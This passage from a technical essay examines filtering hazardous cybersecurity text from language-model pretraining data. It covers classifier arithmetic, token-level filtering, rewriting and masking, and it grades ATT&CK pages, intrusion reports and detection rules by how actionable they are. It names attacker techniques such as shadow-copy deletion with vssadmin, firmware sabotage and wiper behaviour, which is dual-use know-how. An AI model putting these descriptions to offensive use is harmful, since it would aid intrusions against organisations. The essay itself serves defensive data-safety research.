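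Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 documents, of which 10,000 concern cybersecurity. Of these, 500 are instructional and 9,500 are narrative. The first stage has 90% recall on the cybersecurity documents and wrongly passes 1% of the off-topic ones. Among the documents it receives, the second stage has 89% recall on the instructional ones and flags 10% of the narrative ones and none of the off-topic ones.

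| | Instructional | Narrative | Off-topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the collection | 500 | 9,500 | 990,000 |
| Passed to the second stage | 450 | 8,550 | 9,900 |
| Removed | 400 | 855 | 0 |

The filter's overall recall is 0.90 × 0.89, or about 80%. Each stage misses about 50 of the 500 instructional texts, so about 100 go into the training set. The slower model reads 18,900 documents, less than 2% of the collection.

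If the developer stopped after the first stage and removed everything it flagged, the filter would remove 450 instructional texts instead of 400, but it would also remove 8,550 narrative texts and 9,900 pages unrelated to cybersecurity. Adding the second stage lets 50 more instructional texts through and keeps 7,695 of the narrative texts and all the unrelated pages.

The two recall figures are close to the ones OpenAI published for GPT-5.3-Codex, though OpenAI measured its figures on conversations, and its second-stage figure on hard cases. The 10% is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it.

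| Narrative texts the second stage flags | Narrative texts lost | Filter's precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 86 | 82% |
| 5% | 428 | 48% |
| 10% | 855 | 32% |
| 30% | 2,565 | 14% |
| 50% | 4,275 | 9% |

The 30% row roughly matches what OpenAI's results on answers would imply if a tenth of its hard cases were hazardous. Most narrative text should be easier than that, because a typical news story about a break-in is not a borderline case. But a second stage that mistakes reports of harm for harm itself, as Mendu and colleagues' classifiers often did, could do worse than 10%.

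Precision makes the filter look worse than it is, and the share of narrative text lost is a better guide to how much the filter hurts defenders. At 10%, two thirds of the removed documents are narrative, but the model still trains on 91% of the narrative text. Precision also depends on how much of the cyber text is instructional. If 2,000 of the 10,000 documents were instructional instead of 500, precision would rise to 69% with the same classifiers.

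The 855 lost documents wouldn't be a random sample. They would probably be the narrative texts that most resemble instructions, such as intrusion reports that quote commands or name every tool. Defenders often find these reports the most useful, so losing 9% of the documents could mean losing more than 9% of their value.

The calculation also assumes that the first stage finds both kinds of cyber text equally well. The first stage could reach 90% recall overall while finding only 60% of the instructional texts, as long as it found about 92% of the narrative ones. The second stage would then receive 300 instructional texts and remove 267, and overall recall would fall from 80% to 53%. A gap like this could easily arise if the developer trained the topic classifier on security companies' articles and the instructional texts were mostly source code. OpenAI's 90% figure is for cyber content in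 general, so the developer would have to measure the first stage's recall on instructional text separately to detect the problem.

One way to reduce the risk is to loosen the first stage. With 99% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, it would pass on 59,400 documents, about three times as many, and the filter would remove 441 instructional and 941 narrative texts. The slower model would have to read about 40,000 more documents to catch 40 more hazardous ones. That may be reasonable for a filter that runs only once, but only if the second stage clears off-topic pages. If it wrongly flagged 1% of them, the filter would remove another 495 harmless documents.

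Chen and colleagues found with their two-step filter for weapons text that a second stage doesn't always help. A developer should therefore check a filter by training a small model on its output as well as by counting errors.

### Cheap first stages from cyber training corpora

Developers who want more cybersecurity text in their training data have already built topic classifiers that run over the whole web. They keep the text these classifiers find. A hazard filter could use the same classifiers but would send the text for further checks.

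The security company Trend Micro made one such collection, *Primus-FineWeb*, from FineWeb. It took a set of hand-picked security texts, added ten times as much ordinary text from FineWeb, and trained TinyBERT, a very small language model, to tell the two apart. It then used the model to score every document in FineWeb from 0 to 1 and kept those scoring above 0.003.

The score isn't a probability, so a threshold of 0.003 is less permissive than it looks. Trend Micro chose it by dividing the scores into bands, sampling 50 documents from each and having GPT-4o judge whether they were about cybersecurity. Below 0.003, fewer than half were. That threshold suits a company collecting training text, since most of the documents it excludes would be off-topic. It is probably too high for a hazard filter, because nearly half of the documents just below it could still be about cybersecurity, and a second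 stage could remove the rest.

Trend Micro's classifier found 15.3 billion tokens of text, and removing duplicates cut this to 2.57 billion, about a sixth of the original. A developer who removed duplicates before the second stage could run the slower model on much less text. This would also make the labels more consistent, because two slightly different copies of a tutorial might otherwise fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

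The WhitzardAgent Team's *CyberSecurity-100B* (2026) uses methods that take even less computation. A list of keywords and phrases, with exclusions for misleading matches, first narrows a very large web collection to 0.2% of its documents. A logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, then scores these for relevance to cybersecurity. Despite its name, the resulting dataset has about 4.4 billion English tokens, plus a small Chinese portion. Keywords pass only 0.2% of the English documents and about 1% of the Chinese ones in another collection that the team processed, so the 1% of cyber text in the million-document example may be somewhat high.

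The team reported that its Chinese classifier had 97.2% recall and 99.8% precision at one threshold, and 99.3% recall and 94.8% precision at a lower one. The training data had two ordinary texts for each cyber text. If the test data had the same mix, the false-positive rates were about 0.1% and 2.7%. In the million-document example, where off-topic documents outnumber cyber ones by 99 to 1, precision would be about 91% at the first threshold and 27% at the second. Either threshold would be adequate for a first stage, so assuming 90% recall with 1% false positives isn't ambitious.

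But the Chinese test was probably easy. The cyber texts came from 22 specialist sources and the others were random web pages, so the test seldom included a page of source code or a general programming forum that discussed an exploit. Those are the documents that a hazard filter's first stage is most likely to miss.

*CyberSecurity-100B* has seven rule-based detectors that might help with them, at least in English. The detectors look for exploit code, command lines, ordinary source code, configuration files, detection rules, logs with indicators of compromise, and software patches. A single command or network address isn't enough to mark a page as containing code. The team warns that the rules can miss code that a page only refers to and can flag pages by mistake.

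A combined "contains code" flag would be a poor actionability label because it covers detection rules and logs, which defenders write, along with exploits, which attackers can use.

The separate flags would be more useful for deciding which pages the second stage should read. Following OpenAI's practice with Astra, a developer could send it any page flagged by either the topic classifier or the exploit-code detector. This should recover some instructional pages that contain little but code. A ransomware program made of routine functions for listing and encrypting files would still be hard to catch, because a detector might recognise it only as ordinary source code. Sending every page with source code to the second stage would catch the program, but the slower model would then have to read a large part of the web's programming material.

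## Scoring whole documents, passages or single tokens

A filter can remove a whole document, a passage or a single token. The choice matters for intrusion reports because many pages of narrative may surround a few blocks of commands. Developers who train cybersecurity models look for such reports. *MiST* (2026), a project to train language models on security text, used GPT-5-Mini to sort 7,916 blog posts and kept the 2,995 relevant to threat intelligence, in order to collect "concrete, actionable descriptions" of threats and real incidents. A filter that removed every document containing actionable detail could discard much of that collection.

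### One report under three rules

Suppose an intrusion report has 20 passages of 150 tokens each. A classifier gives a score of 0.9 to the two passages that quote the attackers' commands and 0.1 to each of the other 18, and the developer's threshold is 0.5.

| Rule | Score | What the filter removes |
|---|---|---|
| Average the passages | 0.18 | Nothing |
| Take the highest passage | 0.9 | All 3,000 tokens |
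| Judge each passage separately | 0.9 or 0.1 | 300 tokens, or 10% |

Suppose a report has 20 passages, and the two that quote commands score 0.9 while the other 18 score 0.1. The average is (2 × 0.9 + 18 × 0.1) / 20 = 0.18, which is below a threshold of 0.5, so the commands stay in the training data. The average would pass 0.5 only if at least 11 of the 20 passages quoted commands. A threshold of 0.15 would filter out this report, but the average would fall to 0.14 if the same two passages appeared in a report twice as long.

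Taking the maximum catches the commands but also discards 2,700 tokens of narrative. It also wrongly removes long documents more often than short ones. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless passages, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of losing a harmless document with n passages is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is 18% for 20 passages and 63% for 100. Real mistakes tend to cluster in the same documents, so the true figures would probably be lower, but long reports would still be lost most often. Maini and colleagues take the maximum over chunks of a page with one of their classifiers, and Mendu and colleagues did the same when testing someone else's classifier. Taking the maximum is reasonable for a developer who cares mainly about recall.

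With passage filtering, a false alarm removes 150 tokens instead of a whole report. Developers already remove personal data from within documents, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* describes.

Scoring passages or tokens is harder because the classifier must find the right lines as well as the right documents. In *Generative Data Refinement*, Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025) tested a commercial detector of personal data on 479 open-source codebases with 1.2 million lines. The detector flagged most of the codebases that experts had marked, along with many clean ones, but often missed the lines containing the personal data. An actionability classifier that does well on whole documents could have the same weakness, so a developer would need to test it on passages.

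### Filtering single tokens

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford filtered training data by token, the smallest of the three units. They couldn't afford to train models large enough to show dangerous skills, so they used medicine as a stand-in. They wanted a model that knew little medicine but was still good at biology and everything else.

To label the tokens, Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a language model's activations into thousands of features, each of which ideally responds to one recognisable thing. One AI model described each feature in words, and another picked out the medical ones. After discarding features with unreliable descriptions, they had 600. They labeled a token medical if it activated at least two of these features very strongly (four standard deviations above the mean). They then extended the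 label to any neighbouring token that activated at least one, and repeated this until nothing changed, so that the whole phrase "insert the catheter" gets the label, not just the last word.

Running the autoencoder over a full corpus would take too much compute, so a small classifier was trained on 8.2 million of the labeled tokens. The classifier uses the text on both sides of a token, because a word like "virus" may concern medicine or computer security. Its F1 score against the autoencoder's labels was 0.894.

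They compared two ways of using the labels, loss masking and removal. The training loss measures how badly a model predicts each token from the ones before it. Loss masking leaves the flagged tokens out of the sum:

loss = − Σ (1 − hᵢ) × log p(xᵢ | all earlier tokens)

Here hᵢ is 1 if the classifier flagged token xᵢ and 0 if it didn't. The model isn't trained to produce flagged tokens, but it still uses them as context when predicting later tokens. Removal uses the same loss and also replaces every flagged token with a placeholder, so the model never sees the original.

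Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. At 521 million parameters, they compared token and document filtering across a range of thresholds. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering did less damage to biology. A likely explanation is that medical tokens appeared in about 77% of documents, often in small numbers. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents. Only half the tokens in those were medical, and other medical tokens remained scattered through the documents it kept. A worse classifier probably doesn't explain the result, because the document classifier had the higher F1 score (0.941).

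Filtering became more effective as the models grew. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with token removal predicted medical text as poorly as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the equivalent unfiltered model used about 1/30 of the compute. The gap appeared smaller on exam questions, where all the filtered models scored around chance on two medical tests. But the token-filtered models were clearly bad at medicine. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the one trained with masking said the causes were bullying, peer pressure and social media.

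The labels have to be accurate, and the filter has to run from the start of training. Randomly flipping even a small share of the labels made filtering much less effective. In larger models, removing more text could make up for a poor classifier, but it also weakened their other abilities somewhat. Starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it roughly ten times less effective.

Rathi and Radford say filtering is hard to get right for dual-use text, because the developer cares more about what the model will do for a user than about what it knows. They still consider filtering the safer option while other safeguards are so easy to bypass, and they suggest releasing a filtered model to the public and an unfiltered one to trusted users. They also point out that their classifier finds text about medicine, which is only a proxy for the text that makes a model better at medicine. A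 sufficiently capable model might also learn a skill from the few examples the filter misses, or from documents that a search tool supplies later.

### What a test on cybersecurity text would need

Their label marks topic and applies to very small pieces of text. A cyber version used unchanged on the hospital's incident account would blank out "ransomware," "firewall" and most of what makes the account useful. A filter based on actionability would have to remove the instructions and keep the narrative.

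The labels would be the hardest part. Autoencoder features mostly describe what a text is about, so a feature for ransomware would respond to both the incident account and the working program. There may be no feature for "instructions complete enough to follow." Rathi and Radford found that token classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents were only slightly worse, so a developer could have a language model rate sentences and code blocks on the 0 to 4 scale and train on those ratings. This may work less well than it did for medicine, because whether a line of code completes an attack depends on the lines around it, while a sentence can be medical on its own.

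Finding enough text should be easier. *RedSage* filtered a web collection down to about 13 million cybersecurity documents, or 11.7 billion tokens, which a developer could mix with ordinary text. The developer would then train one model on the full mixture and others on the output of document, passage and token filters, each removing the same number of tokens. The developer should also train a model with the same number of cybersecurity tokens removed at random, to show how much of any effect comes from having less security text.

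A good first test would measure how well the model predicts matched pairs of instructional and narrative texts about attacks. A filter that works should make the model worse at predicting the instructional texts while hardly affecting the narrative ones. A topic filter would make it worse at both. The difference in the model's performance on the two kinds of text will probably be smaller than the one between medicine and biology, because they share most of their vocabulary.

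The models should also be tested on exploiting a flaw on an isolated machine, answering questions about real incidents, and ordinary programming, because a model that predicts text well may still fail at practical tasks. A model with 1.8 billion parameters is probably too small to write a working exploit even without filtering, so its failure on that task wouldn't show whether filtering had any effect.

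The test should also check whether the model can make fine distinctions within cybersecurity. Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models could tell medical text from other text, but were noticeably worse than the unfiltered model at telling neurology papers from infectious disease papers. A model for defenders constantly has to make similar distinctions, such as when it matches an incident to an attack technique.

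### Rewriting harmful pages

*Safety Pretraining* rewrites harmful pages rather than removing them. Two classifiers score each page from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe), and the page gets the higher score. One is a language model, Qwen 2.5-7B, with a written rubric, and the other is a small classifier trained on labeled examples. Maini and colleagues also tried Llama 3.1-8B as a scorer, but it often rated harmless pages as unsafe. For example, it gave a 4 to an article about robotic sunglasses, citing "potential radiation exposure."

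Llama 3.1-8B rewrote pages scoring 1 to 3, with the aim of keeping the ideas and explaining why they were sensitive. Each rewrite followed one of several templates for children aged about 11 to 14, such as a podcast, a textbook chapter or a conversation between a parent and child. Early prompts produced text that left out critical details. Rewrites kept more of the facts when the prompt asked for a teacher's script in which every sentence had to be safe if read in isolation.

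The researchers treated pages scoring 4 or 5 more harshly, turning them into dialogues in which someone asks for something harmful and an assistant politely refuses, and then turning those dialogues into moral lessons. This would work badly for intrusion reports. The rubric gives a 4 for "detailed references to illegal activities," which describes the hospital's incident account. That account could lose all its facts and become a conversation about why writing ransomware is wrong.

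Maini and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on successively richer data. They gave each model the usual chat and safety training, then trained it further on maths problems, which tends to weaken a model's refusals. They then measured how often each model complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Raw web pages | 38.8% |
| Only pages scoring 0 | 43.8% |
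| Score-0 pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons | 20.0% |

Removing every page with any sign of harm made the model slightly more compliant, while rewriting those pages made it less compliant. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) also found that models trained only on safe pages were the least safe right after pretraining. This is only weak independent support, because the study uses the same rewritten data and shares several authors with the earlier paper.

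Rathi and Radford, by contrast, removed individual tokens, and after refusal training their model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one. They suggest that a model can easily learn to refuse a subject that was absent from its training data, whereas toxic text is made of words the model has already seen. A filter that kept the narrative text about attacks would leave the subject in the training data, so it might not produce the same increase in refusals.

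The table measures willingness to help, not knowledge, so a model could refuse more often and still have learned every technique in the raw pages. The results also don't show how much useful detail the rewriting kept. Average scores on standard tests hardly changed, but those tests cover subjects such as school science and common sense, and a model could do well on them after losing most of what it had learned about computer break-ins.

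A gentler option is to keep the document intact and add commentary. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* reports using Maini and colleagues' classifier on about 500 million documents and attaching a written reflection to each one that scored 3 or more, which together held 5.5% of the tokens. But adding a reflection on why an attack is wrong leaves the commands in the document just as usable.

### Replacing commands with their purpose

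For an intrusion report, a developer could use a much narrower rewrite in which the language model changes only the two passages that quote commands, replacing each command with a sentence about what it did. The exact line that deleted the backups might become "The attackers used a tool built into Windows to delete the server's backup copies, so the hospital couldn't restore its files."

That passage drops from level 4 to level 2 or lower. The rewriter would keep the tool, the target, the effect and the order of events, and leave out exact syntax, settings and addresses. The appendix to the Medusa advisory could become a list of each command's purpose, but defenders would lose the strings they search their logs for.

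There is some evidence that targeted rewriting keeps useful information. Jiang and colleagues generated 10,000 descriptions of invented companies, each with a current chief executive (public) and an incoming one (private). They trained one model on the raw descriptions, one on versions redacted by the commercial detector, and one on versions rewritten by a language model.

| Training text | Public facts right | Private facts right |
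|---|---|---|
| Raw | 32% | 26% |
| Redacted by the detector | 0% | 0% |
| Rewritten | 25% | 0% |

The detector had removed every name it found, private or not. Deleting every code block from an intrusion report, including logs and detection rules, would be the same mistake. But it is easier to tell a private name from a public one than to separate a command's purpose from its method, so the result for attack text would probably be less clear-cut.

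Rewriting also takes a lot of compute. Jiang and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, it takes about a third of the compute needed to train a model on the same data. Rewriting only the flagged passages would take much less.

### Instructions split across passages

An attack procedure may be spread across a report. One passage names a tool, another ten paragraphs later gives its settings, and a third explains the order of the steps. If each passage scores 0.4 and the threshold is higher, the filter flags none of them, so they stay in the data unchanged whether the developer planned to delete, mask or rewrite flagged text.

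When a developer divides text into 150-token passages, a boundary can split a script into two halves that each look incomplete. Overlapping the passages solves this, but not when the pieces are pages apart. In that case, a judge has to read everything the filter kept and decide whether the pieces together reach level 3. If they do, the developer can remove the one hardest for a reader to replace, which is often the smallest.

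Rewriting offers no special protection against sentences that are dangerous only in combination, because Maini and colleagues' rule only requires each sentence to be safe in isolation. None of the three methods yet handles dangerous combinations spread across different documents. Jiang and colleagues leave to future work the equivalent problem for personal data, in which a reader infers a private fact from several documents.

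### Broken context around a gap

Simple deletion joins text that didn't belong together. For example, "The attackers then ran the following command" might run straight into a paragraph about the ransom note, and the model would learn a false sequence of events. A placeholder avoids this by marking where something is missing. Placeholders seemed to do little harm to Rathi and Radford's models, whose scores outside medicine and biology hardly changed. In code, removing three lines from a script leaves a program that doesn't work, so it is probably better to remove the whole block.

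The main attraction of masking is that it keeps the context intact. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on facts about invented authors and masked the authors' names. The model produced a name in 4.1% of its answers, compared with 34.3% after ordinary training. But it still answered 20.8% of the questions fully correctly, compared with 28.2% after ordinary training and 3.5% before training.

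Masking malicious commands, so that a model reads them without being trained to produce them, would suit a developer who wants the model to recognise such commands in a log without being inclined to write them. However, the sentences after a command often explain how it works, and the model still trains on those with the command in its context. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) gives another example of masked text affecting a model. Its training method masks an invented marker word, and the model learns to change its behaviour when the marker appears, although it is never trained to produce it.

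Masked knowledge is also easier to restore than removed knowledge. When Rathi and Radford retrained their largest models on medical text, the model trained with removal needed about four times as much text as the masked model to match the unfiltered one. This is a good reason to prefer removal for open-weight models, which anyone can retrain.

### Invented and leaked details

Only rewriting can put false statements into the training data. Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, had three small language models rewrite millions of hospital notes, either whole or in chunks of about 150 words, and checked a sample for accuracy. When Llama 3.1 rewrote long notes whole, it kept 31% of the facts. When it rewrote them in chunks, it kept 79%, but the share of its statements that the original supported fell from 90% to 87%,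 because the model had less context and filled in the missing details.

Some of the errors would be serious in a security report. The models sometimes made up names and dates where the originals had blanks, and confused blood pressure with breathing rate. A rewriter given only a 150-token passage might similarly write that a command copied the patient records when it deleted them. It would be safer to give the model the whole report and let it change only the flagged passage. Larger models than those Liu and colleagues used should also make fewer mistakes.

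A rewrite can instead reveal too much. If it names the tool and describes in words every setting and its purpose, a reader with a manual could quickly reconstruct the command. Deletion and masking can also reveal too much if they leave in an explanatory paragraph that the classifier scored too low to flag.

Developers can catch some of these leaks by running the actionability classifier again on the finished document and deleting any passage that still reaches level 3. This won't catch invented facts, because a false account of an attack can score just as low as a true one. Somebody has to check for those by comparing a sample of the rewritten passages with the originals.

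## Sorting ATT&CK entries and intrusion reports by actionability

The hospital's incident account and the working program are invented examples, made to be easy to score. Real defensive texts are more mixed, and two adjacent sentences about the same attack can score 1 and 4. The grades below apply the 0 to 4 scale to one ATT&CK page and one intrusion report. No second rater has checked them, so they illustrate how the scale works on such texts but don't measure how a trained classifier would do.

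### One ATT&CK page

The MITRE ATT&CK page *Inhibit System Recovery* (last changed in May 2026) covers attacks that destroy a victim's means of restoring files. Most of its examples concern shadow copies, the snapshots Windows keeps so that people can recover earlier versions of their files. Ransomware gangs delete these snapshots to give victims more reason to pay.

| Part of the page | What it contains | Level |
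|---|---|---|
| Description | An explanation of the technique, with complete commands for five of six Windows tools | 4 |
| 25 procedure examples | Only that a group or a piece of malware did it | 1 |
| 16 procedure examples | The tool or programming interface as well | 2 |
| 2 procedure examples | Part of a command, or the names of cloud operations | 3 |
| 13 procedure examples | At least one complete command | 4 |
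| Mitigations | Advice on backups and access, with one command that switches recovery on | 0 |
| Detection guidance | Tools and behaviour to watch for | Mostly 2 |

A typical level 1 entry, the one for the Netwalker ransomware, records that it can delete shadow copies to prevent recovery but gives no method. At level 2, the entry for Black Basta also names the Windows tool, vssadmin, and the one for Diavol names the programming interface it calls. At level 4, the entries for Babuk and Qilin give the tool and every option, so a reader with control of a machine could copy the command and run it.

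These levels reflect how much detail MITRE's writers took from their sources more than they reflect the malware. LockBit 3.0 is at level 1 and Babuk at level 4, although both delete the same copies. MITRE's entries for Medusa name only the tool, even though one of their sources is the CISA advisory with the appendix of attackers' commands. In effect, MITRE's writers have already replaced commands with their purposes by hand, as a developer might ask a language model to do.

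A filter that judged each entry separately and removed levels 3 and 4 would keep 41 of the 56 procedure examples. But 25 of those are at level 1, the kind of vague description that Billy Purnell complained about at MITRE's conference, so the result is less useful to defenders than it sounds. The filter would also do little to hide the command, because 12 of the 13 complete entries contain it with only small variations. It would stay in the training data if the filter missed one of those entries, or if it removed them all but overlooked the technique's description.

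The command for deleting shadow copies is also an ordinary part of Windows, which administrators use to free disk space. MITRE's description cites Microsoft's documentation for one of the other tools. The scale covers only text about attacks, so Microsoft's manuals get no score and stay in the training data with the full syntax. The ATT&CK entries are at level 4 because they leave the reader almost nothing to do, but they give an attacker very little uplift.

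Built-in tools also make levels 2 and 4 hard to tell apart. The scale assumes a reader who can follow technical documentation, so once an entry names vssadmin, that reader could probably find the right options in the tool's help text within minutes. A rater who considered only how much work is left for the reader could therefore rate the 16 level 2 entries higher. But that would remove most of what ATT&CK contains about attackers using ordinary Windows tools, so it seems better to keep level 2 for text that names a tool without explaining how to use it, and to accept that the levels are sometimes very close together.

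The mitigations would test whether a classifier was relying on surface cues. One includes a command that turns on the Windows recovery environment. The command looks like the attack commands higher up the page and uses a tool that the description lists among those attackers misuse, but it has the opposite effect. A classifier that had learned to flag any command near the word "recovery" would remove both the fix and the attack commands.

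### An intrusion report

CERT Polska is one of Poland's three national-level incident response teams. Its *Energy Sector Incident Report* describes coordinated attacks on 29 December 2025 against at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The attackers wanted to destroy equipment and data and never asked for a ransom. The farms lost contact with the grid operators but kept generating electricity, and security software stopped the destruction at the heating plant.

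| Part of the report | What it contains | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Who the victims were and what happened | 1 |
| Dated account | The break-ins, tools and movements, from March to December 2025 | 2 |
| Command listings | Commands for opening a computer to remote access, surveying machines and sending out stolen files | 4 |
| Controller sabotage | How the attackers damaged each type of device | 1 to 3 |
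| Malware analysis | The order in which the malware works, the functions it calls, and code fragments | 3 |
| Indicators | File fingerprints and network addresses | 1 |
| Detection rule | Text that appears inside the malware file | 1 |
| ATT&CK tables | One line for each technique | 1 or 2 |

The highest-scoring passages describe less damage than some lower-scoring ones. The printed PowerShell commands change a few settings so that other computers on the network can reach a Windows machine's disk. They work as printed, so they are at level 4 for that action, although it is a preparatory step that administrators sometimes take themselves. On one type of controller at the farms, the attackers used a command meant to delete every file. The device's logs didn't preserve the command, so CERT Polska gives only its purpose, and the passage is at level 1 even though it describes one of the most destructive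 acts in the report.

Another passage on sabotage shows why a filter can't go by formatting. At most of the farms, the attackers logged in to controllers with a default account and uploaded damaged firmware (the software built into a device), which made the controllers restart endlessly. CERT Polska explains in one sentence how the attackers altered the file. The sentence contains no command, but it would save an attacker work, so it belongs at level 3. A classifier that looked for code blocks would miss it and flag the PowerShell.

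The analysis of the malware, DynoWiper, is the hardest part to grade. DynoWiper overwrites parts of each file and then deletes the files. CERT Polska describes step by step how it works, including the Windows functions it uses and the folders it skips. A competent programmer could write something similar from this account, but the assumed reader would need help. Defenders also learn from it that DynoWiper has no way to survive a restart and contacts no server for commands, so they don't need to look for either behavior.

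Indicators of compromise give an attacker almost no help. A file's fingerprint, for example, is a short code calculated from the file, and nobody can rebuild the program from it. However, CERT Polska uploaded the files to malware-sharing platforms for others to analyse, so a person with the fingerprint can look up the program. Raters therefore need a rule about whether the assumed reader may follow references to other sources. For pretraining, it makes sense to answer no, since the model learns only from the text it is given.

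Readers can learn little about a passage from its ATT&CK technique label, as a CERT Polska report illustrates. MITRE cites the report as an example of a technique because attackers in Poland deleted shadow copies. The report's own ATT&CK table gives the same label to a different action, changing the network addresses of devices so that nobody could reach them.

Other intrusion reports mix the levels differently. The DFIR Report's *Apache ActiveMQ Exploit Leads to LockBit Ransomware* (2026) describes an attacker who broke into a company's server in February 2024, lost access a day later, and returned through the same unpatched flaw 18 days after the first break-in. Its case summary is level 2 narrative. The malware configuration is mainly the address and port of the attacker's server, which the analysts recovered by running the code in a simulator. These settings are level 1 because they belong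 to one attacker's infrastructure and would be useless to anyone else.

At the other extreme, The DFIR Report's *Blurring the Lines* (2025) prints almost all of a script that attackers used to read passwords out of a company's backup software. The analysts divide the script into four parts and explain each one, which makes it easier to adapt. This is level 4 text inside a report that is otherwise mostly narrative. The same passage also helps defenders because it shows which stored passwords to change and which Windows log would have recorded the script.

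There doesn't seem to be a published count of how often intrusion reports or ATT&CK pages contain commands or code. The 27% of examples with exact strings on MITRE's page about disabling recovery isn't a good substitute, because attackers usually disable recovery with a short command to a built-in tool, which is easy to quote. A page on deceptive emails would probably have far fewer exact strings. A developer could get a rough count by running rule-based detectors like those in *CyberSecurity-100B* over a collection of reports, then checking a sample by hand to separate attack commands from logs and fixes.

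### What a detection rule needs

Defenders have a serious objection to removing the top two levels. Security software often detects an attack by matching text that the attacker typed, so the passages a filter is most likely to remove can be the most useful for detection. The DFIR Report sells a private collection of more than 170 detection rules that it derived from more than 50 cases, or about three rules per intrusion.

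MITRE's *CAR-2021-01-009* is a public rule for the deletion of shadow copies. Windows can record every program that starts, together with the full command line. MITRE's query first selects those records, using the event numbers that Windows and Sysmon (a Microsoft monitoring tool) give them. It then looks for any of three patterns in the command line:

- the name of vssadmin, followed by the words that make it delete shadow copies
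- the name of a second Windows tool, followed by the words that make it do the same
- the name of vssadmin, followed by the words that change how much disk space the copies may use.

Wildcards between the words match anything else the attacker types, such as a folder name or extra options. A separate part of the query looks for records that Windows makes when its management service accesses shadow copies. This may catch an attacker who deletes the copies without starting a new program.

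An engineer who knew only that a gang had deleted the server's backup copies, a level 1 account, couldn't write any of this. With a level 2 account that named vssadmin, the engineer could write a rule that raised an alarm whenever the tool ran. But vssadmin has legitimate uses, and attackers don't use it only to delete backups. In Poland, they used it to create a shadow copy, from which they stole the company's password database. An alarm for every use would be noisy and wouldn't distinguish deleting backups from stealing passwords.

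An engineer who knew Windows could reconstruct the first pattern from an account that gave both the tool and the purpose. The third pattern is more likely to get lost. Attackers can force Windows to discard shadow copies by shrinking the space reserved for them, and MITRE ATT&CK records that the Ryuk ransomware does this to copies made by other companies' software. "Ryuk deleted the backup copies" would be an accurate summary, but an engineer who relied on it would write a rule for the delete command, and that rule would not detect a command that shrinks the space. Replacing commands with their purpose can therefore hide a gap in a company's defences, because two commands with the same purpose can need different rules.

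A summary can also remove mistakes that an investigator would want to see. The DFIR Report describes how the attacker in the ActiveMQ case mistyped several commands, used an option that the Windows tool doesn't have, and tried to add an account to a group it already belonged to. A rewriter asked only for the purpose of each command might write that the attacker "listed the administrators," even though at least one attempt had the group's name the wrong way round. The errors suggest a person typing by hand, which is useful to know when deciding how to respond.

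In other cases, the exact string doesn't help detection. The same attacker gained full control of a machine using a well-known tool that creates a Windows service named with random letters, so a rule for that name would never match another victim. Defenders need the command's general pattern, in which a newly created service sends its own name through a channel between programs. A report can describe that pattern in an ordinary sentence without including the command.

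MITRE rates its shadow copy rule's coverage of the technique as "Low." Even with the exact words, the rule catches only some of the ways to disable recovery, since it doesn't detect attackers who wipe the boot sector or delete snapshots in the cloud. The exact words matter, but a defender with little else would still miss a lot.

### Whether the rule gives away the command

One reply to the defenders' objection is to keep detection rules in the training data and drop the accounts of how attackers typed their commands. This helps only if the rules contain less of the command than the accounts do. One test is to delete the wildcards and logical operators from a rule and see whether the remaining text would run as a command.

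MITRE's shadow copy rule does badly on this test. For one of its three patterns, the remaining words are the complete command, and for the other two they lack only the options. The same page also includes three test cases for checking the rule, which give all three commands in full. A filter that kept the page because it was "a detection rule" would keep level 4 text.

Other rules for the same behaviour give away more or less.

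| Rule | What it matches | What the reader learns | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Security | One whole command in encoded form | The command, after simple decoding | 4 |
| MITRE's query | The main words of three commands, in order | One complete command and most of two others | 4 |
| ManageEngine | A tool's name and two words anywhere in the command line | The tool and the purpose | 2 |
| ATT&CK's Windows guidance | Six tools and what attackers do with them | The tools, the purpose and a few sample options | 2 or 3 |
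| CERT Polska | Text inside the DynoWiper file | Almost nothing that would help to build it | 1 |

Joe Security's *Delete Shadow Copy Via Powershell* (2019) is a rule that matches a single encoded string. The encoding hides the command from a casual reader, but not from anyone with a standard decoder and perhaps not from a language model. The rule is also fragile, because an attacker who added a space to the command before encoding it would produce a different string.

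The first part of ManageEngine's *Shadow Copies Deletion Using Operating Systems Utilities* is much looser, requiring only one of five programs and two words, in any order. It reveals little beyond what a level 2 account contains, and it would be harder to evade by rearranging the command. However, it would also raise a false alarm when an administrator clears old snapshots.

MITRE ATT&CK's *Behavioral Detection for T1490* (2025) goes further and leaves the command-line pattern for each organisation to fill in. MITRE lists the six Windows tools, the logs that record their use, and settings that defenders should adjust, such as how quickly several recovery features must change to trigger an alarm. An engineer could build a good detection rule from this guidance. It still contains some attack detail, since it includes some sample options and, for network equipment, three operations in the order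 an attacker would use them.

For built-in tools, then, the rules that work better usually reveal less of the attacker's command. A detection engineer generally wants a pattern that still matches when the attacker types something slightly different, and making a pattern more general usually means leaving out part of the command. A developer could keep the looser rules, remove printed test cases, and replace a rule like Joe Security's with a sentence about what it detects.

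CERT Polska's rule for DynoWiper is even more useful to a developer choosing what to keep. It uses YARA, a format for describing files by the text and bytes inside them, and flags a small Windows program that contains any four of five pieces of text. One is the name of a common Windows folder with a space missing, a typo the attackers made in the list of folders that the malware skips. The typo is excellent for detection, because legitimate software is unlikely to contain it, and useless for building malware.

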